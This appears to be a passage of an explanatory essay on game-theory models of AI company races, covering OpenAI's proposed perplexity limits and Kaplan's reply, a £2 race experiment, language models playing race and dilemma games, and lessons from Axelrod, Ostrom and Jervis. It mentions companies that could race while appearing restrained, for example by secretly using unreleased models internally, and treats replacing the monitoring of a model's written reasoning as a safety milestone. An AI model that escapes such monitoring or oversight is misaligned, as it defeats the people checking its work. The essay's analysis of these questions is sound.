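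Pachocki suggested common limits that developers would promise not to cross until they could understand and monitor AI well enough. For example, they might first need a replacement for today's method of monitoring a model's written reasoning. The idea resembles Fudenberg and Koh's safety threshold. Perplexity would measure capability, and the monitoring milestone would measure safety. But the threshold in their model rises steadily, while researchers might reach the monitoring milestone late or never.

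Eight days later, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, an essay by Altman and Brockman, called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) reported that the limits could loosen as safety techniques improved and people became more capable. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) also reported that companies would have to show that their safeguards worked before each increase in capability.

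OpenAI supported the proposal by publishing data that companies usually keep secret: the log-perplexity of 13 of its models on a set of its own code. Cotra and Denain calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since then, roughly seven times as fast.

This acceleration would leave little time to enforce a limit. Pachocki expects important new abilities to appear when log-perplexity is between about 0.70 and 0.68. A company would take about 11 months to cross that range at the older rate, but about seven weeks at the newer one. The estimate is rough because OpenAI had little test data. The philosopher Toby Ord has also suggested that the way OpenAI measured perplexity may explain the shape of the curve.

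Comparing companies is harder than tracking one because they divide text differently into tokens, the pieces that models read. Davidmanheim (2026) points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, which lowers its perplexity per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 120. If one divides the passage into 100 tokens and the other into 150, their average losses are 1.2 and 0.8. A limit that stopped training when average loss fell below 1 would stop the second company but not the first, although their models predict equally well.

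Dividing the total by the number of words or characters would fix this problem. But Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the score also depends on the test data and on how each company trains its models. An independent evaluator could give every model the same private test, although companies might argue about what the test should include.

### Kaplan's reply

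Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own loss curve and offered to work with other companies on shared measures. He thought loss was an excellent research tool but had drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which developers reward a model for doing tasks well. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) picks out two problems from Kaplan's post. A limit on pretraining would encourage companies to get more out of reinforcement learning, and they could use the wait to find better ways to train models.

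A limit on pretraining could miss much of the progress companies make, as OpenAI's history shows. Lorica compares OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the improvement came from reinforcement learning. Mowshowitz observes that OpenAI's pretraining hardly improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. If companies had agreed in 2023 to stop at GPT-4's perplexity, they could have kept most of the progress of those three years without breaking the agreement.

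A perplexity limit could still do some good. Pretraining has been improving quickly again since early 2026, so a limit would now restrict something important. It would also catch gains from better algorithms, which a limit on computing power would miss. But if companies responded by putting more effort into reinforcement learning, they might slow down less than one would expect from perplexity alone, and Lorica notes that reinforcement learning has alignment problems of its own.

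### Several kinds of restraint

Even a perfect measure of a model's capability would cover only part of what a company does. A company can be cautious in one way and reckless in another.

| Decision | A cautious choice | How a company could still race |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Delay a more capable model | Get more out of existing models |
| Internal use | Limit how much AI research AI can do | Use a powerful model in secret to build the next one |
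| Release | Wait for more safety tests | Keep training while customers wait |
| Outside access | Let evaluators see unreleased models | Go at full speed while they watch |

If each of these decisions had only two options, a company would have 16 possible combinations, and a table for two companies would have 256 cells. Real companies have far more than two options for each decision.

A company that delays a release may be racing faster than before if it uses the unreleased model to speed up its own research. Such a delay is especially easy for customers and rivals to misread as restraint. When Amodei called for a slowdown, he was worried about progress sped up in this way.

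Publishing research is ambiguous too. It spreads dangerous knowledge, but in Gan's model companies slow down if they all immediately publish everything they learn about capabilities, because none can get ahead by hurrying. Real companies would probably publish late and keep some findings private, and foreign rivals could read what they did publish.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how a company divides its computing power. The last measure is close to the choice in Gan's model, so inspectors would need something like it to enforce a common rule on research.

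Using several measures makes a limit harder to evade but also harder to agree on. If OpenAI scored better on one measure and Anthropic on another, each would have a reason to argue for the measure that restricted its rival more.

### The reply that limits bring back two choices

Defenders of two-by-two games can reply that an agreement turns a matter of degree into a yes-or-no question, because each company either keeps to the agreed limit or doesn't. In the example at the start of this section, a company that breaks a limit always does best by going back to 0.8, so nobody needs to consider the speeds in between.

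| Agreed limit | Cheating alone (T) | Both keep to the limit (R) | Both race (P) | Keeping to the limit alone (S) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.55 | 0.1 | −0.8 | −1.25 |
| 0.5 | −0.0125 | −0.125 | −0.8 | −0.9125 |

Both rows are prisoner's dilemmas, and the table works well for studying whether the companies will comply. Fudenberg and Koh's results also support this reply. Firms in their model can choose any speed, but in the two patterns they study, a firm only ever pauses, matches the speed of safety or races.

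The reply doesn't help companies decide where to set the limit. The two rows have the same order of payoffs, yet a penalty of 0.2 would enforce the limit of 0.5 but not the limit of 0.2. Someone who knew only that both were prisoner's dilemmas wouldn't know how large a penalty each limit needs, which is the most useful fact about the two games.

Choosing the limit may be the hardest part for AI, because nobody knows which level of perplexity is dangerous. Mowshowitz quotes the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level. Companies will reach a dangerous level while keeping their promises if the limit is too loose, and they will have more reason to break it if it is too strict.

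The reply also assumes that breaking a limit is the only way to respond to it. In Gan's model, when one company nearly stops its capability research, its rivals cut theirs from 50 to 35 percent. A table in which the rivals' only options were 50 percent and 0.06 percent would leave out this partial response, and so would misstate what the first company had achieved.

A common limit also affects the leader first. Suppose the limit is a log-perplexity of 0.70, the leader is at 0.71 and its rival is at 0.80. The leader has to stop almost immediately, but at the recent rate of progress the rival could continue at full speed for nearly eight months without breaking the agreement. Pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's model works similarly, with the leader waiting while the follower catches up. During those months only the leader has to decide whether to keep its promise, and it has to decide before it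 can find out whether its rival will stop at the limit too.

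## How people and AI models play race games

The models so far show what players would do if they always chose the action with the best expected payoff, but real players may not do so. In a race, players can also react to things that a single payoff table leaves out, such as a rival's last move, a lead that both can see and a danger that grows as the race goes on. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (July 2026) reports what happened when researchers put people in such a race.

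### An AI race for a £2 prize

The researchers recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished. They paired the participants and asked each to run a company competing for technological supremacy. In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time. Safe moved a player forward one step, and Unsafe moved them one and a half. Unsafe also earned more in that round whatever the rival did. If Unsafe is treated as racing, each round had the payoffs given earlier: 2.4 points for T, 2 for P, 1 for R and 0.6 for S. Each point was worth 2 pence.

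The race lasted at least five rounds. After the fifth round and each later one, it had a 20 percent chance of ending, which gives an average of nine rounds. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, or £2, and tied players split the prize.

However, a winner who had chosen Unsafe risked a setback that wiped out all their points from the race. The risk was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group, for a winner who had chosen Unsafe in every round, and half that for one who had done so in half the rounds. Tied players faced the risk too, but losers didn't. After each round, both players could see each other's choices, progress and accumulated risk.

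### One race, several games

Each round is a game of Deadlock, so an analyst looking at one round at a time would see no reason for the players to want an agreement.

Over the whole race, the payoffs also include the prize and the setback. Two players who always choose Safe will tie, so in an average race each gets half the prize, or 50 points, plus 1 point in each of nine rounds, for a total of 59. Two players who always choose Unsafe also tie, and each gets 50 plus 18, or 68, if they escape a setback. With a maximum risk of *m*, each expects 68 × (1 − *m*), which is less than 59 when *m* is above about 13 percent.

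If one player always chooses Unsafe and the other always chooses Safe, the unsafe player's expected payoff is 121.6 × (1 − *m*), while the safe player gets 5.4. The game over the whole race therefore depends on *m*.

| Maximum risk (*m*) | T | R | P | S | Game over the whole race | Confidence needed to stay safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 109.4 | 59 | 61.2 | 5.4 | Deadlock | No confidence is enough |
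| 30% | 85.1 | 59 | 47.6 | 5.4 | Prisoner's dilemma | No confidence is enough |
| 60% | 48.6 | 59 | 27.2 | 5.4 | Stag hunt | 68% |
| 90% | 12.2 | 59 | 6.8 | 5.4 | Stag hunt | 3% |

People in the 60 and 90 percent groups played Deadlock in every round and a stag hunt over the whole race. Nobody played a prisoner's dilemma, either in a round or over the race, because the experiment had no 30 percent group.

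The table assumes that each player picks one action and keeps it. If players can switch, one could open with Unsafe and then copy the rival's previous move. Against a rival who always chooses Safe, this player wins by half a step after taking only one risk. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90 percent, the player averages about 99 points, compared with 59 for staying safe throughout. Both players always choosing Safe is therefore not an equilibrium at any of the three risk levels in the experiment.

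A rival who opens with Safe and then copies is harder to exploit, because the two players end up taking turns to choose Unsafe. At a maximum risk of 90 percent, the player who opened with Unsafe still wins the nine-round race, but runs a 50 percent risk of a setback and expects only about 57 points. At a maximum risk of 60 percent, the same player expects about 76 points, so exploiting the rival is still worthwhile. In a comparison of four simple strategies (always Safe, always Unsafe and the two kinds of copying), mutual safety was an equilibrium at 90 percent but not at 60 percent. The 60 percent race is therefore Deadlock if each round is treated as a separate game, a stag hunt if players commit to one action for the whole race, and a game in which only racing is stable if they can switch.

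### Players who copy success

The experiment adapts an evolutionary game theory model from *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019). Players in this kind of model tend to copy others who are doing better, rather than calculate their best action, and the researchers work out which strategies become common. In the 2019 model, players must complete a fixed number of steps to win a large prize. Unsafe players move faster but risk losing everything they have earned.

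Suppose the prize is close enough to matter far more than earnings along the way, and unsafe players move 1.5 times as fast as safe ones. When the risk of a setback is above 33 percent, everyone is better off if all players are safe, but safe behaviour spreads only when the risk is above 78 percent. Between those figures, players copy one another into a race that leaves them all worse off, and Han and colleagues think regulation is useful only in this range. The payoff table here is a prisoner's dilemma up to a risk of 67 percent, and from 67 to 78 percent it is a stag hunt in which racing is still risk-dominant.

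At a risk of 60 percent, unsafe players take over when the prize is close, but safe players and those who copy their rival do better when it is very far away.

### What people did

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs an evolutionary model of the experiment and calculates how often players should choose Unsafe if they strongly favour whatever pays best. People's actual choices were very different from the model's predictions.

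| Maximum risk | Unsafe choices in the model | Unsafe choices by people |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99% | 64% |
| 60% | 98% | 56% |
| 90% | 2% | 56% |

Before collecting any data, the experimenters planned to test whether people would play more safely at 90 percent than at 60 percent, but they found no such difference. People's attitudes to risk, measured by asking them to choose between gambles, didn't predict their choices in the game either. The experimenters later added a 10 percent group, which chose Unsafe somewhat more often.

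Mistrust doesn't easily explain the result at 90 percent, because a player choosing one action for the whole race should stay safe there even if the rival has only a 3 percent chance of doing the same. Many players may have focused on the next round, where Unsafe always earned more points. If so, they were playing Deadlock rather than the stag hunt in the analyst's table.

The experimenters could fit an evolutionary model to people's choices only by making payoffs matter much less. In the best-fitting version, a player who meets someone earning 50 more points has about a 62 percent chance of copying that person's strategy, whereas copying is practically certain in the version that strongly favours success.

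The clearest influence on people was the rival's previous move. The odds that a player would choose Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just chosen it. Many people also copy their partners in repeated prisoner's dilemmas, so this response isn't specific to races.

The evidence that falling behind makes people less safe is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The researchers analysed the effect of a player's position in four ways, and only one showed a statistically significant effect of this kind, which applied when both players had just chosen Safe. But the estimates suggest that players who had just chosen Unsafe were more likely to choose it again if they were further ahead. Unsafe choices also create leads, so it is hard to tell how a lead affects later choices. The researchers hadn't planned any of these analyses in advance. The one significant result resembles Fudenberg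 and Koh's pacing, in which the follower races and the leader waits, but supports it only weakly.

### AI models in the same race

In August 2026, Pham and colleagues reported an experiment in which seven language models played the same race against copies of themselves. Over the first five rounds, choices varied far more between models than people's choices did between risk levels.

| Player | Unsafe choices |
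|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
| Three Gemini Flash models | 73% to 83% |

Most individual models were also less varied than people. Pham and colleagues used software to group similar sequences of play and found eleven common patterns. People used all eleven, while GPT-5-nano played 95 percent of its races in just three and Claude Opus 5 used only two. GPT-5.4-nano was an exception. Its average was close to the human one, but it played differently from people, and about half its races fit none of the patterns.

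Claude Opus 5's choices most closely matched the whole-race payoff table. It chose Unsafe almost every time at a maximum risk of 10 percent and almost never at 90 percent. It chose Unsafe 33 percent of the time on average, which implies that it almost never did so at a maximum risk of 60 percent. At each risk level, it reached the equilibrium that was best for both players, which was mutual racing in Deadlock and mutual safety in the two stag hunts. But it was playing against a copy of itself, which makes coordination much easier than it would be between two companies.

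The models' choices also depended heavily on how their instructions described the person they were playing. Pham and colleagues varied the description of each company's head from very cautious to very fond of risk. Among the models they tested this way, moving from one extreme to the other raised the share of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points.

It isn't clear how well the models understood the race. The researchers checked this most thoroughly with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model that wasn't one of the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time, but correctly worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22 percent of the time and expected payoffs 17 percent of the time. More capable models may do much better, but a sensible-looking choice doesn't prove that a model has calculated the consequences.

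### The same payoffs in different words

GT-HarmBench covers more kinds of games but has no repeated rounds. Cobben and colleagues gave its 1,535 scenarios to 15 models, all from 2025 or earlier, and measured how often two copies of the same model reached an outcome with the highest total payoff.

| Game | Best joint outcome |
|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 47% |
| Stag hunt | 57% |
| Chicken | 77% |

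On average, the models did better in chicken than in the stag hunt, even though the stag hunt is the only one of the three games in which mutual restraint is an equilibrium. The disastrous result of mutual racing in chicken may have made the models more careful. The scoring was also more lenient there, since an outcome in which only one side yields often counts as just as good as one in which both do. Individual models differed greatly. In the prisoner's dilemma, Claude 4.5 Opus reached the best joint outcome 98 percent of the time and Grok 4.1 Fast only 2 percent.

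Wording also affected the models' choices, as it did for the students who played the Community Game and the Wall Street Game. When Cobben and colleagues added numerical payoffs to the stories for the prisoner's dilemma and chicken, the best joint outcome became about 11 percentage points less common. When they gave the models only the payoffs, the models played the selfish equilibrium of the prisoner's dilemma about 91 percent of the time. A payoff table may therefore best predict a model's choices when the model sees little else.

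When researchers told models playing chicken that the players had exchanged messages before choosing, the share of games ending in a crash rose from 6 to 26 percent. Models that expected the other side to swerve often drove straight on, which is the best reply to a swerve.

### From players to companies

A £2 prize is tiny compared with what AI companies compete for, and people may cooperate less when more money is at stake. Burton-Chellew and West (2012) found this pattern among contestants on the British game show Golden Balls in *Correlates of Cooperation in a One-Shot High-Stakes Televised Prisoners' Dilemma*. *Moral Bargain Hunters Purchase Moral Righteousness When it is Cheap* describes a similar pattern in experiments where people played for several stakes at once. Those who refused to cooperate at all in a separate game for 1,000 yen still cooperated about 72 percent of the time at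 the lowest stake, but only about 25 percent at the highest.

Experiments with small stakes may exaggerate how much restraint companies would show in a prisoner's dilemma. The effect of higher stakes is harder to predict in a stag hunt, where a selfish player who trusts the rival to hold back already has a reason to do the same. Larger sums also increase what a reckless winner can lose.

The players in the experiment were also individuals, with no colleagues, investors or government to satisfy. Role-playing exercises are closer to real companies in this respect. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws lessons from 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a game in which participants act as governments and AI companies. The facilitators recalled that players acting as companies emphasised safety to governments but often gave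 it low priority internally. Cooperation usually required a government to step in, and deception was common even after players agreed to slow down.

These are the organisers' impressions rather than measurements. The organisers designed the game partly to raise awareness of catastrophic risks from AI, so its rules may encourage the kind of race they describe. But the two-player experiment couldn't have produced a gap between what companies told governments and what the companies did, because its players had no one to report to.

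The biggest difference from real companies may be in the payoffs. The experimenters told people exactly what each choice would earn and how large the risk was, which no AI company knows. They also made the danger private, so one player's disaster did not hurt the other. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90 percent, a player whose rival always chose Unsafe could choose Safe once and Unsafe from then on, finish half a step behind, and keep about 17 points for certain. A player who matched the rival from the start would expect about 7.

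Losing a race does not protect a player from a shared hazard. In Han and colleagues' model, the thresholds stay the same if the racers share the setback, but people may react differently to a danger that someone else creates. Experimenters could test this by changing one rule so that either player's Unsafe choices could wipe out both players' points.

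## What simple games can still explain

The evolutionary model of the £2 race wrongly predicted that people would become much more careful at the highest risk. But people also use simple games for other purposes, and a game that predicts poorly may still be useful for one of them.

| Use | Example for AI companies | What the game has to get right |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting behaviour | Will the companies slow down next year? | The players, their payoffs and how they choose |
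| Explaining an event | Why did several company heads call for slower development in September 2026? | What actually caused the event |
| Showing that an outcome is possible | Could companies that all fear a race still race? | Assumptions that could be true together |
| Organising a disagreement | Do two experts disagree about the danger, or about how far to trust rivals? | The points on which people differ |

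### Predicting what companies will do

Two-by-two games are weakest at prediction. Continued racing fits several of them, so it is little evidence of which game the companies are in. The games' predictions differ more when conditions change. In a test nobody has been able to run, every company would suddenly see what its rivals were training. Companies in a stag hunt might then stop racing, while those in a prisoner's dilemma would carry on.

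Practice can bring people's choices closer to what game theory predicts, but companies can't practise the arrival of AGI. *Prisoner's Dilemma doesn't explain much* (Northcott and Alexandrova, 2015) acknowledges that most laboratory subjects eventually learn to defect in one-shot prisoner's dilemmas, although many cooperate at first.

It is easier to predict whether a change will make players more or less likely to cooperate than to predict how many will cooperate. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) used the stag hunt and the prisoner's dilemma to work out what should make cooperation between states more likely, and cited laboratory results in support. In the notation used for AI companies, cooperation becomes more likely if the value of mutual restraint (R) or restraint alone (S) rises, if the value of racing alone (T) or mutual racing (P) falls, or if each player grows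 more confident that the other will cooperate.

Discussions of AI tend to neglect S, the payoff for holding back while a rival races. Jervis argued that a proposal to guarantee fair payment for the property of white Rhodesians who left the country would encourage them to stay, because nobody would need to rush out before the others. A guarantee for AI companies could work similarly. In RAND's model with c at 2, a company should hold back only if it is more than 80 percent sure that its rival will too. If a government promised a payment worth 1 to any company that held back while its rival raced, the threshold would fall to 60 percent. The government would pay nothing if both companies held back. At c = 1.5, however, the same promise would not stop the companies from racing, because racing would still be dominant.

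### Explaining an event

Northcott and Alexandrova count almost 16,000 articles about the prisoner's dilemma since 1960, but find very few that use it to explain a particular event in detail. They say such an explanation has to be causal, showing that the players' situation and reasoning produced the outcome and that different incentives would have produced a different one. A payoff table can't show this without evidence of who the players were, what they wanted and what they knew.

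The best-known attempt is the political scientist Robert Axelrod's 1984 analysis of the informal truces of the First World War. Along parts of the Western Front, enemy soldiers agreed not to shoot at mealtimes or at certain areas, even though senior commanders kept pressing them to fight. Axelrod argued that the units facing each other were in a repeated prisoner's dilemma with no known end. A truce could then last if both sides followed tit-for-tat, which means cooperating first and then copying the other side's last move.

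Many details of the trench truces fit the model. Soldiers retaliated when the other side broke a truce, but only to a limited extent. They showed the damage they could do by shooting accurately at an empty barn. When a new unit arrived, experienced soldiers taught it the local rules. The truces broke down after headquarters began to order frequent raids on enemy trenches. Soldiers couldn't fake a raid because headquarters expected prisoners or casualties as proof. Each real attack then led to another.

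Northcott and Alexandrova compared Axelrod's account with its main source, a 1980 study by the historian Ashworth, and found that much of it didn't fit:

- Soldiers typically retaliated about three times as strongly as tit-for-tat requires.
- Two sides that both play tit-for-tat should never break a truce, but breaches were common.
- Soldiers came to see keeping a truce as a moral duty. Axelrod accepted that this helped truces last and that the game left it out.
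- By Ashworth's estimate, truces existed only about a quarter of the time, and the game can't explain why most of the front had none.

Ashworth could explain the last of these facts. Truces formed almost entirely between non-elite units, whose attitudes and incentives differed from those of elite units. Ashworth also described bargaining within each army. Infantry under shellfire asked their own gunners to shell the enemy's infantry, who would then press the enemy's gunners to stop. A table that treats each army as a single player can't represent this tactic.

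Northcott and Alexandrova also doubt that the game helped anyone find the right explanation. The soldiers already understood that restraint depended on reciprocity, and many predicted that the raids would end the truces. One wrote a story in which the Germans spare both sides a raid by handing over the body of a dead comrade, on condition that the British bury him decently.

Some of this criticism is too strict. A theory of why truces lasted can be right even if it doesn't explain how they began. Axelrod's account of the raids is also a proper causal claim, since it identifies what changed and why that mattered. And tit-for-tat is only one way to play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, so breaches count against Axelrod's version more than against the game. But Northcott and Alexandrova point out that nobody has applied a better version to the trenches. Examples from biology are also rare. In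 one review they cite, the only convincing case of a prisoner's dilemma in nature involves a virus.

A similar problem arises with the calls for slower AI development in September 2026. Raising R, the payoff for mutual restraint, would fit the facts but only summarise the reasons Amodei had already given. Calling the competition a stag hunt instead of a prisoner's dilemma wouldn't help much, since justifying the new label would require the same detailed evidence.

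### When people forget that an assumption is an assumption

The political economist Elinor Ostrom was more worried about policy. In *Reflections on the Commons*, the first chapter of *Governing the Commons*, Ostrom (1990) praises the prisoner's dilemma for showing how rational people can produce results that are bad for all of them, but she sees a danger when policymakers use it as a metaphor. An analyst holds the rules of the game fixed to make the problem easier to study, and readers then assume that the people involved can't change the rules in reality. Unlike the two prisoners, people who share a pasture or a fishery often can change them.

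Ostrom's example has two herders on one meadow. If both limit their animals, each earns 10. If neither does, each earns nothing. A herder who cheats alone earns 11, while the other loses 1. Each herder does better by cheating whatever the other does, so some writers concluded that only government control could save the meadow, and others that only private ownership could. Ostrom added a third option, a binding contract written by the herders themselves. With these payoffs, any penalty above 1 would stop them cheating, and each herder would gain by paying anything less than 10 to have the contract enforced.

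Ostrom then described a real case, the fishery at Alanya in Turkey, where about 100 fishers had been competing for the best spots, sometimes violently. From the early 1970s, members of the local cooperative spent more than ten years working out a system in which the fishers draw lots for named locations each September. They then move one location east every day until January, and west after that, so everyone gets a turn at the best spots. Cheating is hard because a fisher whose turn it is at a good spot will be there to use it. The fishers have settled the few disputes in the local coffeehouse.

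AI companies have also tried to change their own rules by promising evaluators access and agreeing to regular meetings. But Alanya gives limited grounds for optimism about these efforts. The fishers could see one another's boats, while companies can train models in secret. A mistake at Alanya might mean a poor season, so the fishers could spend ten years on trial and error. National legislation also gave them some help by granting cooperatives authority over local arrangements. American companies that make a similar agreement may be breaking antitrust law. Ostrom warned that contracts like the herders' are not a panacea.

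Her warning still applies to the claim that AI companies have to race because they are in a prisoner's dilemma. The dilemma follows from payoffs that companies, investors and governments can change, though perhaps not easily. Northcott and Alexandrova make the related point that a game is a sound basis for advising players only if it describes their situation correctly.

### Showing that an outcome is possible

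A game can show that something is possible without describing any real company accurately. *Credible worlds* (Sugden, 2001) defends economists' simple models in a similar way. One of its examples is Thomas Schelling's checkerboard model, in which people from two groups move house if too few of their neighbours belong to their own group. The groups can end up living almost entirely apart even though everyone would have been content in a mixed neighbourhood.

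Sugden argues that such a model describes an imaginary world, not a simplified version of a real city, and that we have to judge whether the real world works in a similar way. We can be more confident that it does if the imaginary world is credible, meaning that it could have been real. In a passage quoted in the University of Basel's *Introduction on Modeling*, Sugden adds that the model's assumptions must fit what we know about causes in the real world, as well as agree with one another.

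By this standard, the basic race game does quite well. Companies compete for customers and researchers, their leaders say they fear the technology, and no company can be sure what the others will do. It is easy to believe that two such companies would race even though both would rather slow down together. The game therefore provides a reply to people who say that company heads would stop if they were really worried.

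The stag hunt is also a credible model, and it shows how stopping could be in a company's interest if its rivals stop too, contrary to the claim that it never is. Both games describe possible situations, so we can't determine from the games alone which situation we are in.

*Credible worlds, capacities and mechanisms* (Sugden 2009) compares the credible-worlds account with two others. One treats modelling as a way to explore concepts that may later become part of a real explanation. The other treats a model as a tool for isolating what a single cause tends to do. For example, a payoff table might isolate the effect of fearing a rival, but this is useful only if the fear has a similar effect when the factors left out of the table are present.

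### Organising a disagreement

A 1903 British army memo, quoted in Jervis's 1978 article, shows how leaving out one cell of a payoff table can bias an argument. The memo considered whether Britain should build a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. It compared what would happen if only Britain built one, if only Russia did, and if both did, and concluded that Britain should build. It never mentioned the possibility that neither would. Someone who says that an AI company must race because its rival will otherwise win has also left out the outcome in which neither races. Filling in all four cells doesn't prove that mutual restraint is achievable, but anyone arguing for a race then has to explain why it isn't.

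Political scientists argued about this use of games in the 1980s. Snidal (1985), in *The Game Theory of International Politics*, distinguished models from metaphors, which connect a game to the world only loosely. A model's logic forces its assumptions and conclusions to be consistent, and it can lead to unexpected results. One such result in RAND's model is that no shared danger, however large, gives a country a reason to hold back alone.

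Snidal also thought that researchers should treat "other things being equal" as a reason to improve a model, not as an excuse for leaving things out. He expected the hardest cases to involve an intermediate number of unequal states that can do little to treat one another differently. This description fits the leading AI companies well. There are only a handful, they differ in size, and one that slows down falls behind all its rivals at once, including any it doesn't trust.

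Jervis helped to popularise these games but later set out their limits. In *Realism, Game Theory, and Cooperation* (1988), he complains that researchers take preferences as given, without asking where they come from, how they change or how often prisoner's dilemmas occur. He also thinks they pay too little attention to how an issue comes to offer some choices and not others. In AI, a table with "race" and "hold back" as its only actions reduces the issue to speed, though people could also argue about which kinds of AI to build.

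He also found the word "cooperation" a problem. Two companies might agree that cooperation would be good while one of them means sharing test results and the other means stopping training. A payoff table can reveal this disagreement if the companies have to define each action before they fill in the numbers, but otherwise it will hide the disagreement.

### A robustness test

At least three lessons from simple games matter for AI companies. A lesson is worth relying on if it still holds without the assumptions that critics attack.

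| Lesson | Uncertain payoffs | Divided companies | Active outsiders | Continuous speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual incentives can produce an outcome that all the players dislike | Holds, unless the companies actually prefer mutual racing | Holds for whoever controls the pace | Holds until someone changes the incentives enough | Holds |
| Willingness to hold back can depend on assurance about rivals | Holds, but nobody knows how much assurance is enough | Holds, but the assurance has to cover future leaders too | Holds in some cases, but a large penalty makes assurance unnecessary | Holds if companies can react to one another |
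| Higher shared risk favours restraint | Holds only if a company thinks its own restraint can lower the risk | Holds only if people who see the risk can affect the pace | Depends on how outsiders respond to the risk | Holds in Fudenberg and Koh's model |

**Individual incentives can produce an outcome that all the players dislike.** This lesson holds up best. Uncertainty can make the problem worse, as in Baliga and Sjöström's arms race model. The lesson still applies when players have more than two actions, since two companies that can choose any speed may both go faster than either would like. It also applies to more than two players. Jervis notes in his 1988 article that the prisoner's dilemma and the problem of paying for public goods differ technically, but share an equilibrium that leaves everyone worse off than they could have been.

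However, "all" covers only the players in the table, which may leave out many of the people a race affects. The consumers who sued over the alleged slowdown in September 2026, for example, wanted the companies to keep competing. Inside a company, sales staff may like a race that the researchers hate.

**A company's willingness to hold back can depend on assurance that its rivals will too.** In a stag hunt, uncertainty about the danger changes how much assurance a company needs, but assurance still matters. Internal divisions make it harder to provide. Jervis pointed out that leaders committed to peace can't bind their successors. The same is true of an AI company's chief executive, whom the board may replace.

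Outsiders can make assurance about a rival's behavior more important by fining only companies that race alone, or they can make it unnecessary by imposing a large enough fine on every company that races. If companies can choose any speed, rather than only whether to race, assurance matters when they can respond to one another's moves. It changes nothing when each company chooses once and its best speed is the same whatever its rival does.

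**Higher shared risk favours restraint.** This is the least reliable of the three lessons, because a danger gives a company a reason to hold back only if holding back reduces it. Suppose two companies are in RAND's game, with the gain from accelerating still at 1.6, and a third developer may create the same danger whatever the first two do.

| Chance that the third developer races anyway | Confidence needed in the other company when c = 8 | When c = 16 |
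|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 10% |
| 50% | 40% | 20% |
| 70% | 67% | 33% |
| 90% | No confidence is enough | No confidence is enough |

If holding back gives the companies a good chance of avoiding the danger, doubling the danger halves how confident each company must be that the other will hold back too. But if there is a 90 percent chance that somebody else will build the AI anyway, the companies remain in a prisoner's dilemma even when the danger is set at 16. Two people could therefore agree that AI is extremely dangerous and still disagree about whether a company should slow down, because one of them thinks somebody else will build it anyway.

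The risk also has to change how the people who set the pace act, and Samuel Marks's account of Anthropic suggests that worry alone may not be enough. A government that learns of a greater danger may penalize racing, or may decide that beating foreign rivals is even more important. The players in the £2 race didn't respond to the highest risk either, although that risk was private rather than shared.

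The lesson holds better when speed is continuous. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, higher risk and greater concern for future profits both favour pacing. Faster safety research also helps, but if risk grows in proportion to how far capability is ahead of safety, constant racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as the companies can advance capability.

### What does not survive

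The robustness test leaves little support for the idea that a single game correctly describes AI competition. Even the £2 race, with its published rules and payoffs, could correctly be described as one game over a single round and another over the whole race. Real companies make many decisions, so they could be in a prisoner's dilemma over product launches and a stag hunt over AI that improves itself.

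A prisoner's dilemma makes racing inevitable only if nobody can change the payoffs and the companies either choose once or know which round will be the last. Repetition, penalties, guarantees or a shared fear of disaster can each make restraint stable. But restraint isn't inevitable even when everyone sees the danger, because mutual racing remains an equilibrium in every stag hunt.

Exact thresholds, such as the 94 percent confidence that RAND's model requires at c = 1.7, are unreliable because nobody has measured g or c for a real company. They do show how strongly the answer depends on the assumptions.

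### Questions to ask about a payoff table

A reader who comes across a payoff table about AI companies can test it with a few questions:

1. What exactly would a company do if it "held back", and could it race in some other way at the same time?
2. Who chose the payoffs, and what evidence did they use?
3. How far would the closest pair of payoffs have to move before the game changed?
4. How much danger would remain if only one company held back, or if both did and someone else raced?
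5. Who inside each company could reverse its choice?
6. Which payoffs could the companies, their investors or a government change, and what would it cost them?
7. Can each company see what the other has done in time to respond?
8. What would we expect to see if the companies were playing a different game?
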